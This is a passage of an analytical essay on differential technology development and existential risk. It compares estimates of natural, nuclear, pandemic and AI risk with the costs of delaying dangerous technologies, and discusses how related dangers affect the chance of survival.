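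Their main evidence that a society can change the order comes from clean energy, where public support has helped low-emission technologies catch up with fossil fuels. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total quantity shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%, so early buyers who pay high prices can help make panels cheap sooner. But solar power had a ready market, since everyone wants electricity, while many protective technologies have none.

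Nielsen argues that markets make products safer when customers can see the danger, but provide much less safety when the harm falls on strangers, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three of them crashed within a year. Other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could refuse to fly. The buyer of a machine that makes DNA, however, bears very little of the risk of a pandemic, so the market, left to itself, will tend to deliver the machine before the protection.

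Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered his own version in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He calls his position "d/acc". According to the d/acc research group, the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, differential or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin wants to favour technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and technologies that small groups can use without relying on large ones (*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, 2025). Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thought the essay combined ideas that people usually treat as opposed, such as slowing down and going faster.

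Buterin's second criterion changes the list of technologies worth promoting. In 2002, Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies that reduce many risks, because it helps governments enforce rules. A network of cameras run by the state would fail that criterion even if it stopped some attacks. Buterin believes the balance between attack and defence shapes politics as well as war. In an interview, he contrasted island powers, whose relative safety allowed them to become open and democratic, with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered.

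His ideas have had some practical effect. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, advertised a programme for people who wanted to start companies making defensive technology. The programme covered their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

Some versions of the principle cover more than technology. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who apply it to all intellectual progress, including philosophy. Christiano guessed that progress in the social sciences improves the balance on average, while progress in the hard sciences worsens it, since better institutions help people deal with the results of the hard sciences.

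### Engineered pathogens: a worked case

Biology poses an obvious danger, and early detection is one of several obvious protections against it. Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, a warning 30 days earlier arrives when there are only 1/64 as many. Health workers can then trace and isolate infected people before there are too many to find. Monitoring wastewater can give such a warning because infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material whether or not they have seen a doctor. If the system looks for any new sequence that is spreading, nobody has to guess which pathogen an attacker will choose.

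A warning is much more useful if a vaccine is ready, so Sandberg suggests developing vaccines against whole classes of pathogens before an outbreak. He also wants the screening of synthetic DNA orders to do more than compare each order with a list of known pathogens. People who own a DNA synthesizer can make DNA without placing an order, so screening will have to cover the machines too.

Suppose that many people will be able to engineer a dangerous pathogen in 20 years, and that good detection and vaccines will arrive in 30. During the ten years between, the hazard rate from engineered pathogens is 0.5% a year. It then falls to 0.05% a year, because the protection stops nine attacks in ten. The unprotected decade adds 0.05 to the cumulative risk.

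If all of biology jumps ahead by five years, the unprotected period begins in year 15 and ends in year 25, so it is just as long and dangerous. If all of biology moves twice as fast, the period shrinks to five years and adds 0.025. If funders bring only the protection forward by ten years, it arrives together with the danger. The society spends that decade at a risk of 0.05% a year, which adds 0.005.

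Even a small change in the order helps. The risk falls by 0.45 percentage points for each year earlier the protection arrives. Delaying the danger by a year reduces the risk slightly more, by 0.5 points, but may also delay treatments that depend on the same biology. The protection would be useful even if nobody ever attacked, because natural diseases spread in the same way.

### Telling protection from danger

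This case depends on people being able to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen, a physicist who has written about risks from technology, doubts that they often can. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles would make war more likely, even though it looked purely defensive. A country that felt safe from retaliation would have less reason to hold back from striking first, and its rival might attack before the shield was ready. Even vaccines can help an aggressor that immunises its own people and then releases the disease.

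Nielsen still counts vaccines as protective overall, and the details of a project can remove much of the doubt. A vaccine that every country can make gives an attacker little advantage, while a secret one might be part of a weapons programme. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of designing technologies that work only when used for defence. The doubt about the missile shield is harder to remove because, as Nielsen suggests in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), its effect may depend on whether it arrives before or after several countries have large missile arsenals. A permanent list of protective technologies could not account for this timing.

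Opinions about what is protective also change. Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity should try to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help control nanotechnology but not the other way round. Nielsen suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence as protective, though he thinks it may turn out to be essential for protection.

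Changing the order is also difficult when the same research produces both the danger and the defence. The mathematician John von Neumann thought this was generally true of useful and harmful techniques, writing in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". A cure may depend on the technology that caused the harm. In that case, slowing down could be wise before the harmful technology arrives, but afterwards it would only delay the cure.

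This defeats the strategy, however, only if research on protection brings the danger forward by nearly as much as it brings the protection forward. In the pathogen example, bringing the danger forward by a year adds 0.5 points of risk, and bringing the protection forward by a year removes 0.45. The research is therefore worthwhile as long as it hastens the danger by less than 0.9 years for each year it hastens the protection. Wastewater monitoring probably meets this condition easily, but making a virus more dangerous in order to study it may not. Some work on AI safety may not meet it either, since Nielsen and others have argued that such work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer.

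Even experts struggle to predict the effects of technologies. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers then used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells both stories, thinks people can still predict the effects of some technologies. It was clear before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Effects are also easier to predict when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does.

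Sandberg adds that funders don't all have to judge correctly, because a useful project needs only one backer. If ten funders each have a 30% chance of recognising its value, the chance that at least one will fund it is 97%. But a harmful project also needs only one backer. If each of the ten has only a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a protective one, the chance that at least one will fund it is 65%. Having many funders therefore works well only if they share information and listen to one another's objections. Nielsen similarly recommends regular reviews by independent people with different views.

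Sandbrink and colleagues have made more modest claims over time. In the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022), they proposed a principle of responsible innovation. In the December 2023 revision of the abstract, they describe the approach as one lens among several and say it can't replace broader governance. This partly answers Nielsen's complaint that the principle treats more technology as the solution to the problems technology causes, and so gives more power to the people who build it. Sandbrink and colleagues also see merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and the design of institutions.

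Some dangers might have no technological defence. Nielsen imagines a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, and self-replicating machines that anyone could build and nobody could stop. He considers the black hole implausible, but not the machines. Sandberg prefers speeding up protection to slowing down danger, partly because new research money is more popular than restrictions. But if no protection is possible, survival would depend on preventing the dangerous technology from being developed.

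## How large the risks are that grow with waiting

Preventing or postponing a dangerous technology leaves people exposed for longer to the dangers they already face. A decade of delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point if the state risk is 0.1% a year, but by only 0.01 points if it is 0.001% a year. If ten more years of research would make a new technology safer by 0.1 points, that gain would be ten times the loss from waiting at the lower rate, but only a tenth of it at the higher rate.

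### Natural causes

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's long survival to estimate an upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural causes. This record covers every natural danger, including any that a list of asteroids, eruptions and other known hazards might leave out. The genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their extinct relatives, is about two million years old. If its chance of extinction had been one in 870,000 each year, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is probably lower.

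A genus can outlive any one of its species, so this record is a less direct guide to *Homo sapiens*. The species' own record of about 200,000 years gives a ceiling of one in 87,000 by the same test. A much more cautious test, which excludes only rates that would have given the species at most a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, gives a ceiling of one in 14,000.

One problem with this reasoning is that only survivors can look back and count the years. If a species takes 200,000 years to develop science, every species that learns to date its own fossils will find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous its world.

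Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by modelling the time a species needs to become capable of such research. If that time varies by chance, the bias is small. In a very dangerous world, most surviving species would have developed science unusually fast, so their histories would be short. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science after a million years, a typical surviving species would have reached science in about 1,000 years. Humanity's long history is therefore evidence against such a world. In the simplest version of the model, the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two.

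The ceilings fail only if science always takes almost the same length of time to develop, so that no species could acquire it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The rates of known hazards are also consistent with the ceilings. Asteroids at least 5 km across arrive about once every six million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

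*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoids the bias in another way for events that would destroy the whole planet. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. The paper concludes with 99.9% confidence that natural events of this kind happen less than once in a billion years.

If the natural risk is one in 870,000 a year, a century's delay lowers the chance of survival by about 0.01 percentage points. At the upper limit for *Homo sapiens* alone, the reduction is about 0.1 points. In the earlier example, a step carries a 10% risk that halves with every 35 years of study. If nature were the only other danger, the society should study that step for about 370 years. Asteroids, often cited as a danger that progress removes, therefore give people almost no reason to hurry.

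The ceiling assumes that nature is no more dangerous to people now than it was to their ancestors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report a warning from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, that modern civilisation has weaknesses early humans did not. Air travel spreads diseases, and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. These effects would have to be large to change the conclusion. Natural disease would pose an extinction risk of one in 1,000 a year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious ceiling allows, and 870 times as dangerous as the lowest one allows.

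### Forecasts of human-made danger

No comparable record exists for dangers that people have created in the last century, so estimates of them rest on judgement. The largest organised attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. These are the median chances that each group gave for extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000:

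| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% |

The experts in the first three rows specialize in the danger listed. The totals for all causes come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They needn't equal the sum of the rows, because medians can't simply be added and people may have had other dangers in mind too.

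Nobody can check these forecasts for decades, so to encourage care, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. This may not mean that better forecasters are less worried, because the superforecasters did better only by predicting other superforecasters well, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

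### Nuclear war

For nuclear weapons to cause extinction, someone would have to use one, the conflict would have to grow into a very large war, and the war would have to kill almost everyone. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of how much forecasters and specialists agree about the first two steps. The third step is much less likely than either of those, so the chance of extinction can be low even when the chance of war is high.

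Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. If every such war caused extinction, the experts' figure would be above 0.22% a year, the level beyond which no wait was worthwhile in the earlier example.

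But few wars that killed ten million people would cause human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the experts gave 8%. Dividing their forecasts of nuclear extinction by these figures suggests that the superforecasters gave such a catastrophe about a 2% chance of ending in extinction, and the experts about 7%. A war that killed ten million would be far smaller, so it would be even less likely to cause extinction. Spread over the years to 2100, the forecasts of nuclear extinction come to about 0.001% a year for the superforecasters and 0.007% for the experts.

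Past experience does little to narrow this range. By a common statistical rule, 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe rule out only rates above about 4% a year. Some forecasters counted near misses instead, but they had to guess how close each had come to war. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, a one-in-three chance of war would make the extinction risk that year more than 250 times their lowest upper limit for the annual risk from natural causes.

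The main dispute about extinction from nuclear war concerns nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail for years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one group of modellers who estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could starve more than five billion people, and another who expect much less soot and milder effects. Even in the worse case, some people in the southern hemisphere or on remote islands might survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats.

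The tournament's definition of extinction also leaves out permanent collapse. Someone who thinks such a collapse is likely after a nuclear war should therefore put the state risk above these forecasts.

The risk may also change while people wait. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which describes a survey with the same medians for 2045, reports that participants considered a shared channel for crisis communication the most promising of the policies they assessed. A pause that gave governments time to set one up would add less risk than today's rate implies.

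### Engineered pandemics

Estimates for pathogens vary even more. Bridget Williams, who wrote up these results with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with Ord's estimate of a 3.3% chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2120. His estimate is about three times the tournament experts' figure for extinction and nearly 300 times the superforecasters'.

The experts' median comes from only seven people. The organisers recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than most specialists. The organisers also feared that a debate about extinction from pathogens would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about that risk only in separate surveys, where nobody had to defend their numbers to anyone else.

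The two groups disagreed greatly about the total risk but roughly agreed about several specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states or terrorists. This is hard to explain. Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their estimates of the total with their estimates for particular routes. The experts may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen.

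These figures may not include newer dangers. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. They feared that these bacteria could escape predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. However, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a 2017 judgement that extinction from a biological weapon is extremely unlikely, and note that Thorstad has criticised Ord's figure as too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins don't think anyone can give a robust probability.

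### Clancy and the value of faster science

The economist Matt Clancy (2024) used the same forecasts to assess whether faster science is worth the danger. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, he compared the past benefits of science with the harm that engineered pandemics might do. He works for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds projects to make science more productive and so has a practical interest in the answer.

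In the interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, Clancy describes how a project to speed up science could backfire. Suppose that better ways of choosing research proposals make science 10% faster, so that after ten years it is about a year ahead. A cheap method of engineering viruses then arrives in year nine instead of year ten. If very capable AI arrives in year ten and can protect people from such viruses, the project has added a year of danger. The project doesn't make the AI arrive earlier too, because AI companies work largely outside the academic system that it speeds up.

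Clancy estimates the benefits of science from its effects on income and health. Ignoring the new dangers science creates, he finds that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then supposes that at some point science makes engineered pandemics possible and the yearly risk jumps. He calls the period that follows the "time of perils", a phrase he uses only for biological dangers.

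Effects in the distant future count for little in the model because it includes an assumed 2% chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends are no longer a guide. An effect 50 years away therefore has about 36% of the weight of the same effect today.

If there is no danger to civilisation itself, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of people a year, or about 12 million at today's population. Clancy finds that the tournament forecasts imply far fewer deaths, and the result holds when he changes his assumptions about population growth, health and when the danger begins.

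The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear, because a catastrophe that ends civilisation also destroys everything that would have come later. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do, but yearly deaths only 20 times as high. If the experts are right, then in one version of his model faster science does more harm than good for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present wellbeing. If the superforecasters are right, that threshold would rise to 14,000 years, assuming it scales in simple proportion to the risk. Most economists would consider that a very large value for the future, but someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years would not.

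Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He also considered whether faster science might offset its own risks by making the dangerous period safer. As a benchmark, he assumed that an extra year of science would cut the new risks by about as much as a year of science now cuts deaths from all causes, and found that this made little difference. Scientists can change direction quickly (about one paper in 20 was about COVID-19 after the pandemic began), but solutions often depend on decades of earlier work.

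He thinks it is about equally likely that the knowledge needed to engineer such pathogens already exists and that AI will eventually help people assemble it regardless of science policy. In that case, slowing science would sacrifice its benefits without delaying the danger.

The tournament forecasts also suggest that the danger may not keep rising. The experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. These figures imply a risk of about 0.15% a year before 2030, 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05% a year after that. The superforecasters' answers imply a smaller rise, from about 0.03% a year before 2030 to 0.06% between 2030 and 2050, and then a slight fall to about 0.05%. Clancy sees something like a time of perils in both sets of forecasts.

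### Comparing AI with everything else

Two writers have compared the risk from advanced AI with the other risks people face while waiting for it. The first was Nick Beckstead, in the calculation described earlier, which he made for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy project. On the 2008 survey's figures, bringing AI forward by a year removed about 0.16 percentage points of other risk. It therefore made people safer overall unless it raised the risk from AI by more than 3.3% of its original level.

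The 2022 tournament gives very different inputs. The experts' total was 6%, of which AI made up about 3 points, so other dangers contribute about 0.04 points a year. With these numbers, bringing AI forward by a year makes people safer only if the relative increase in the risk from AI is less than about 1.3%. In a survey after the tournament, experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. Using that figure for AI risk lowers the limit to about 0.6%. These inputs make Beckstead's model less favourable to haste, mainly because the later respondents were much less worried about everything except AI.

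Stephen McAleese made the second comparison in 2022, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guessed that superintelligent AI built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. He compared this with Ord's estimates for nature, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics, which add up to about 0.003% a year. A year of research would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting would add. If these were the only other risks, he wrote, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk.

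He was less sure once he included dangers from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics and inventions nobody has foreseen. By Ord's estimates, these have about an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, nearly as high as the 10% for AI. If AI came first and went well, it might help people get past the others. But spread evenly over the century, these dangers add only about 0.09 percentage points of risk a year, less than a tenth of what McAleese expected from research. They would justify hurrying only if many were likely to arrive soon, or if research were much less productive than he guessed.

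Some of McAleese's inputs are now out of date. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI by about 2041, but by July 2026 they expected it in 2032. If researchers made steady progress, as he assumed, they would have reduced the 50% risk only to 40% by 2032. He also assumed that existing AI systems, such as GPT-3, added no serious danger while people waited. Gan's model includes a risk from running the current system during a pause, and that risk grows as AI improves.

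### The Great Filter

The absence of visible alien civilisations may mean that the risks of waiting are higher than any of these estimates. Kenzi Amodei's argument against Bostrom depends on the location of the Great Filter, the hardest stage in a civilisation's development. If it lies ahead of humanity, the danger probably comes before advanced AI.

*Superintelligence 27* gives a reason to think that the filter, the hard stage that very few planets get past, lies ahead of us. Many more planets would reach our present stage if the filter comes after it than if it comes before. On one way of reasoning from our own existence, we should favour the theory on which more observers are in our position, and so should expect the filter to be in the future.

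The implied risk could be very large. If 99 in 100 civilisations at our stage died out within 500 years, the hazard rate would be about 0.9% a year. The argument's main weakness is that it relies on a disputed way of reasoning. Without that reasoning, the filter could easily lie in the past, which would leave the estimate of future risk unchanged.

The argument is also a poor guide to pace, because other civilisations presumably included some that hurried and some that waited. If nearly all of them failed, neither policy can have helped much. This counts against the proposal by one reader of the notes to race to build robots that could copy themselves and spread through space. The reader reasoned that nobody can tell which path leads to extinction, so nobody can slow that path down.

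### The range of yearly risk

The table converts the main estimates into average yearly rates and applies them to the earlier example of a step with a 10% risk.

| Basis of the estimate | State risk per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, at the lowest ceiling | 0.0001% | 370 years |
| Superforecasters in 2022, nuclear weapons and pathogens | 0.001% | 260 years |
| Ord's figures for existing dangers, as McAleese added them up | 0.003% | 210 years |
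| Superforecasters in 2022, everything except AI | 0.008% | 160 years |
| Experts in 2022, everything except AI | 0.04% | 80 years |
| Ord's figures for existing dangers and new technologies except AI | 0.09% | 40 years |
| Survey in 2008, everything except AI | 0.16% | 15 years |

The waits assume that the step would end all the risk in the row, and they would be longer if the step ended only part of that risk. The 2008 survey is the oldest of these sources, and Beckstead himself had little confidence in it. Without it, the estimates that include human-made dangers range from about 0.001% to 0.1% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1%, the top of that range.

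Which part of the range applies depends on what people would be delaying. If they paused all dangerous technology, they would mostly face the dangers that already exist, and the evidence suggests a risk of between 0.001% and 0.01% a year. If they delayed AI alone, other fields such as biology would keep advancing, and the risk could be from about 0.01% to 0.1% a year.

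## Whether the obstacles are independent of one another

Forecasters usually estimate the risks of nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI separately. Both models multiply the chances of getting past each danger, which gives the right answer only if the dangers are independent. The true chance of survival is higher than the product if the dangers share a cause, and lower if one can set off another.

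### What independence does to the numbers

Suppose a society faces ten obstacles and has a 10% chance of failing each. If the obstacles are independent, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a single hidden weakness determines whether it overcomes each one, the society will overcome either all ten or none, so its chance of survival is 90%.

In an intermediate case, the society is equally likely to be competent and never fail, or careless and have a 20% chance of failing at each obstacle. Someone who can't tell which it is would still estimate a 10% chance of failure at each obstacle. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 55%.

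The table shows how much it helps to face fewer obstacles, whether because faster progress leaves less time for some of them to arrive or because researchers have solved them.

| How the obstacles are related | Survival with ten | With nine | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 39% | 59% |
| Society is competent or careless | 55% | 57% | 66% |
| One weakness decides them all | 90% | 90% | 90% |

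Speed and research on particular dangers both help less when the obstacles have a common cause, because a careless society will probably fail at one of the remaining obstacles. Making the society more competent helps much more. If reforms raised its chance of being competent from 50% to 60%, its chance of survival would rise from 55% to 64%. This nine-point gain is nearly seven times the gain from removing one obstacle, though the reforms might be much harder to achieve.

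A common cause can also make risk seem to decline over time. If the society in the intermediate case gets past five obstacles, the chance that it is competent rises from 50% to 75%, and the estimated chance that it will fail the sixth falls from 10% to 5%. The estimate falls because we have learned more about the society, not because the society has changed, so it is no evidence that wealth or technology has made it safer.

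### A shared cause

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes dangers that share a cause by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls people have drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

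Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventing it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

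He traces the danger to two gaps in government. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, which leaves the world exposed to weapons that anyone could make. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake, so the world is also exposed to weapons that give an advantage to whichever country strikes first.

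Rivalry between states can also reduce the time available for research. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Slower technological progress in general would not have removed that fear.

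If many dangers share a cause, building a common capacity to prevent them is especially valuable. Bostrom argues that extremely effective policing and strong global governance would together protect civilisation from most "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. He also argues that people would need to build this capacity in advance, because someone might publish a way to cause mass destruction and leave governments only hours or days to respond, while treaties and monitoring systems take years to set up. Governments may also fail to act on a clear danger. Both superpowers acknowledged the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

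*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that a global state with such powers would itself be a catastrophic risk. It would have to crush opposition to stay in power, and some of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own people. According to the essay, a government able to prevent a catastrophe also might not always choose to. Existing states can solve many problems within their borders, but often subsidise the activities that cause them.

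Bostrom acknowledges much of this. He warns that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He presents the dangers of new technology as one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the harm. He also suggests starting with smaller measures, such as requiring background checks for staff in some biology laboratories. Another is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else, so that fewer people would own the machines that make it.

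Even so, the objection is right that relying on one authority has a drawback. When countries make their own rules, some may avoid a mistake that others make, whereas a mistake by a world government would affect everyone. Separate rules give less protection against an engineered plague, because one careless country could release it and endanger all the others.

The shared capacity also has several parts, so governments cannot simply increase it. Bostrom points out that states with strong control over their citizens have fought the bloodiest wars, so better policing at home might make conflict between countries worse. Changing people's motives might also achieve little. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because a handful of attackers could be enough to destroy it.

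Some dangers come from ignorance rather than weak government. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Scientists in a well-governed world could make the same kind of mistake, so such dangers call for research on the particular technology.

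### When one disaster leads to another

In a cascade, one disaster makes another more likely or harder to survive. Bostrom imagines a world where nuclear bombs are easy to make. In the darker version, law and order break down, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and famine and disease follow.

Technology can set off a cascade before anyone uses a new weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that very rapid progress could let one great power overtake another, which might tempt the leading country to start a war while it was still ahead. Rapid industrial growth could make such a war worse by letting countries build nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's. They think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with current arsenals but would be much more likely with ones that large.

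Treating obstacles as independent can hide the danger of disasters that civilisation would survive if they happened alone. Suppose a society has a 10% chance of failing to overcome a technological obstacle in normal times, and a 30% chance while it is recovering from a severe but survivable pandemic. If there is a 20% chance that it will be recovering when the obstacle arrives, its overall chance of failure is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%. The possibility of a pandemic therefore adds four percentage points to the risk.

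Moving faster does not reduce the number of technological obstacles a society meets while it is weak, if technology keeps advancing during the recovery. In the arrival model, suppose that disasters of this kind come twice a century on average, that recovery takes ten years, and that technological obstacles arrive at an average rate of 0.03 per unit of technology. A society that advances 100 units in a century suffers two disasters on average. It advances 20 units while recovering from them, so it meets an average of 0.6 obstacles while weak. At double speed, it covers the same 100 units in 50 years and suffers one disaster on average, but it advances 20 units during that recovery, so the average is still 0.6.

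If the society could recover in five years instead of ten, the number would fall to 0.3. The society could also pause dangerous research after each disaster until it had recovered, which would add about 20 years to the journey at the original speed. Cascades are therefore a reason to favour work on shared capacity, such as food reserves and hospitals that can cope with a surge of patients. Research on particular dangers helps when it can break the link between two disasters. A reliable way to tell a natural outbreak from a biological attack, for example, might stop a government from retaliating by mistake.

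### Inventions that protect against several dangers

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* rejects the version of the urn in which draws are independent, because it leaves no room for protective inventions. Bostrom doesn't defend that version either. He suggests imagining elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one drags others along, and textures that give clues to a ball's colour. He also describes vulnerabilities that open when a dangerous technology arrives and close when protection becomes affordable. The criticism therefore corrects the simple picture without refuting his hypothesis. Even if most dangerous inventions have a remedy, one that arrives long before its remedy could still devastate civilisation. Others may have no remedy, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons might be among them.

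The critical essay argues that these links favour speed. If every dangerous invention has a remedy, faster progress shortens the time between the two. Having more people inventing at once also makes the remedy more likely to arrive before the danger or at the same time.

But people have to distribute a remedy as well as invent it, as a commenter on the essay objected. An attacker needs to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine may have to reach billions of people. Suppose researchers invent a remedy five years after the danger appears and distributing it takes five more. Doubling the speed of research would cut the unprotected period from ten years to seven and a half. Even if the remedy appeared on the same day as the danger, people would still be unprotected for the five years it took to distribute.

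It can be worth taking a large risk to develop a technology that would remove many dangers at once. Beckstead and McAleese both treat safe AI as such a technology when they compare its risk with other risks. The acceptable risk depends on how the other dangers are related. Suppose a dangerous step would remove all ten obstacles in the first example. If the only alternative is to face them, the step improves the society's chance of survival as long as its risk is below 65%. The limit falls to 45% in the intermediate case, and to 10% if one weakness determines whether the society survives all ten obstacles.

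Anyone who wrongly assumes that the obstacles are independent could therefore accept far too much risk. A careless society would probably handle the step badly too, so taking it is a worse gamble for the society that seems to need it most.

If an invention protects against many dangers, people have a reason to develop it sooner, but not to speed up everything else. The same invention may also make some dangers worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of AI surveillance, which could help governments find people planning a biological attack or a coup. It could also help authoritarian governments find dissenters.

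### Dangers that arrive together

Even unrelated dangers are harder to deal with if they arrive at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that the scientific, technological and political changes from 1925 to 2025 had all happened within ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

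The experiment assumes that people don't speed up along with technology. In a second version, technology changes at its historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will cause a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that this would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over ten years, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment that AI can't easily speed up. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

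When dangers arrive closer together, a government is less able to deal with them one at a time. Suppose each danger takes two years to bring under control, and new ones arrive at random, on average once every ten years. The chance that another arrives before the government has finished is about 18%. If they arrive once a year on average, it is about 86%. When dangers overlap, the same ministers, inspectors and hospitals have to handle more than one emergency at once.

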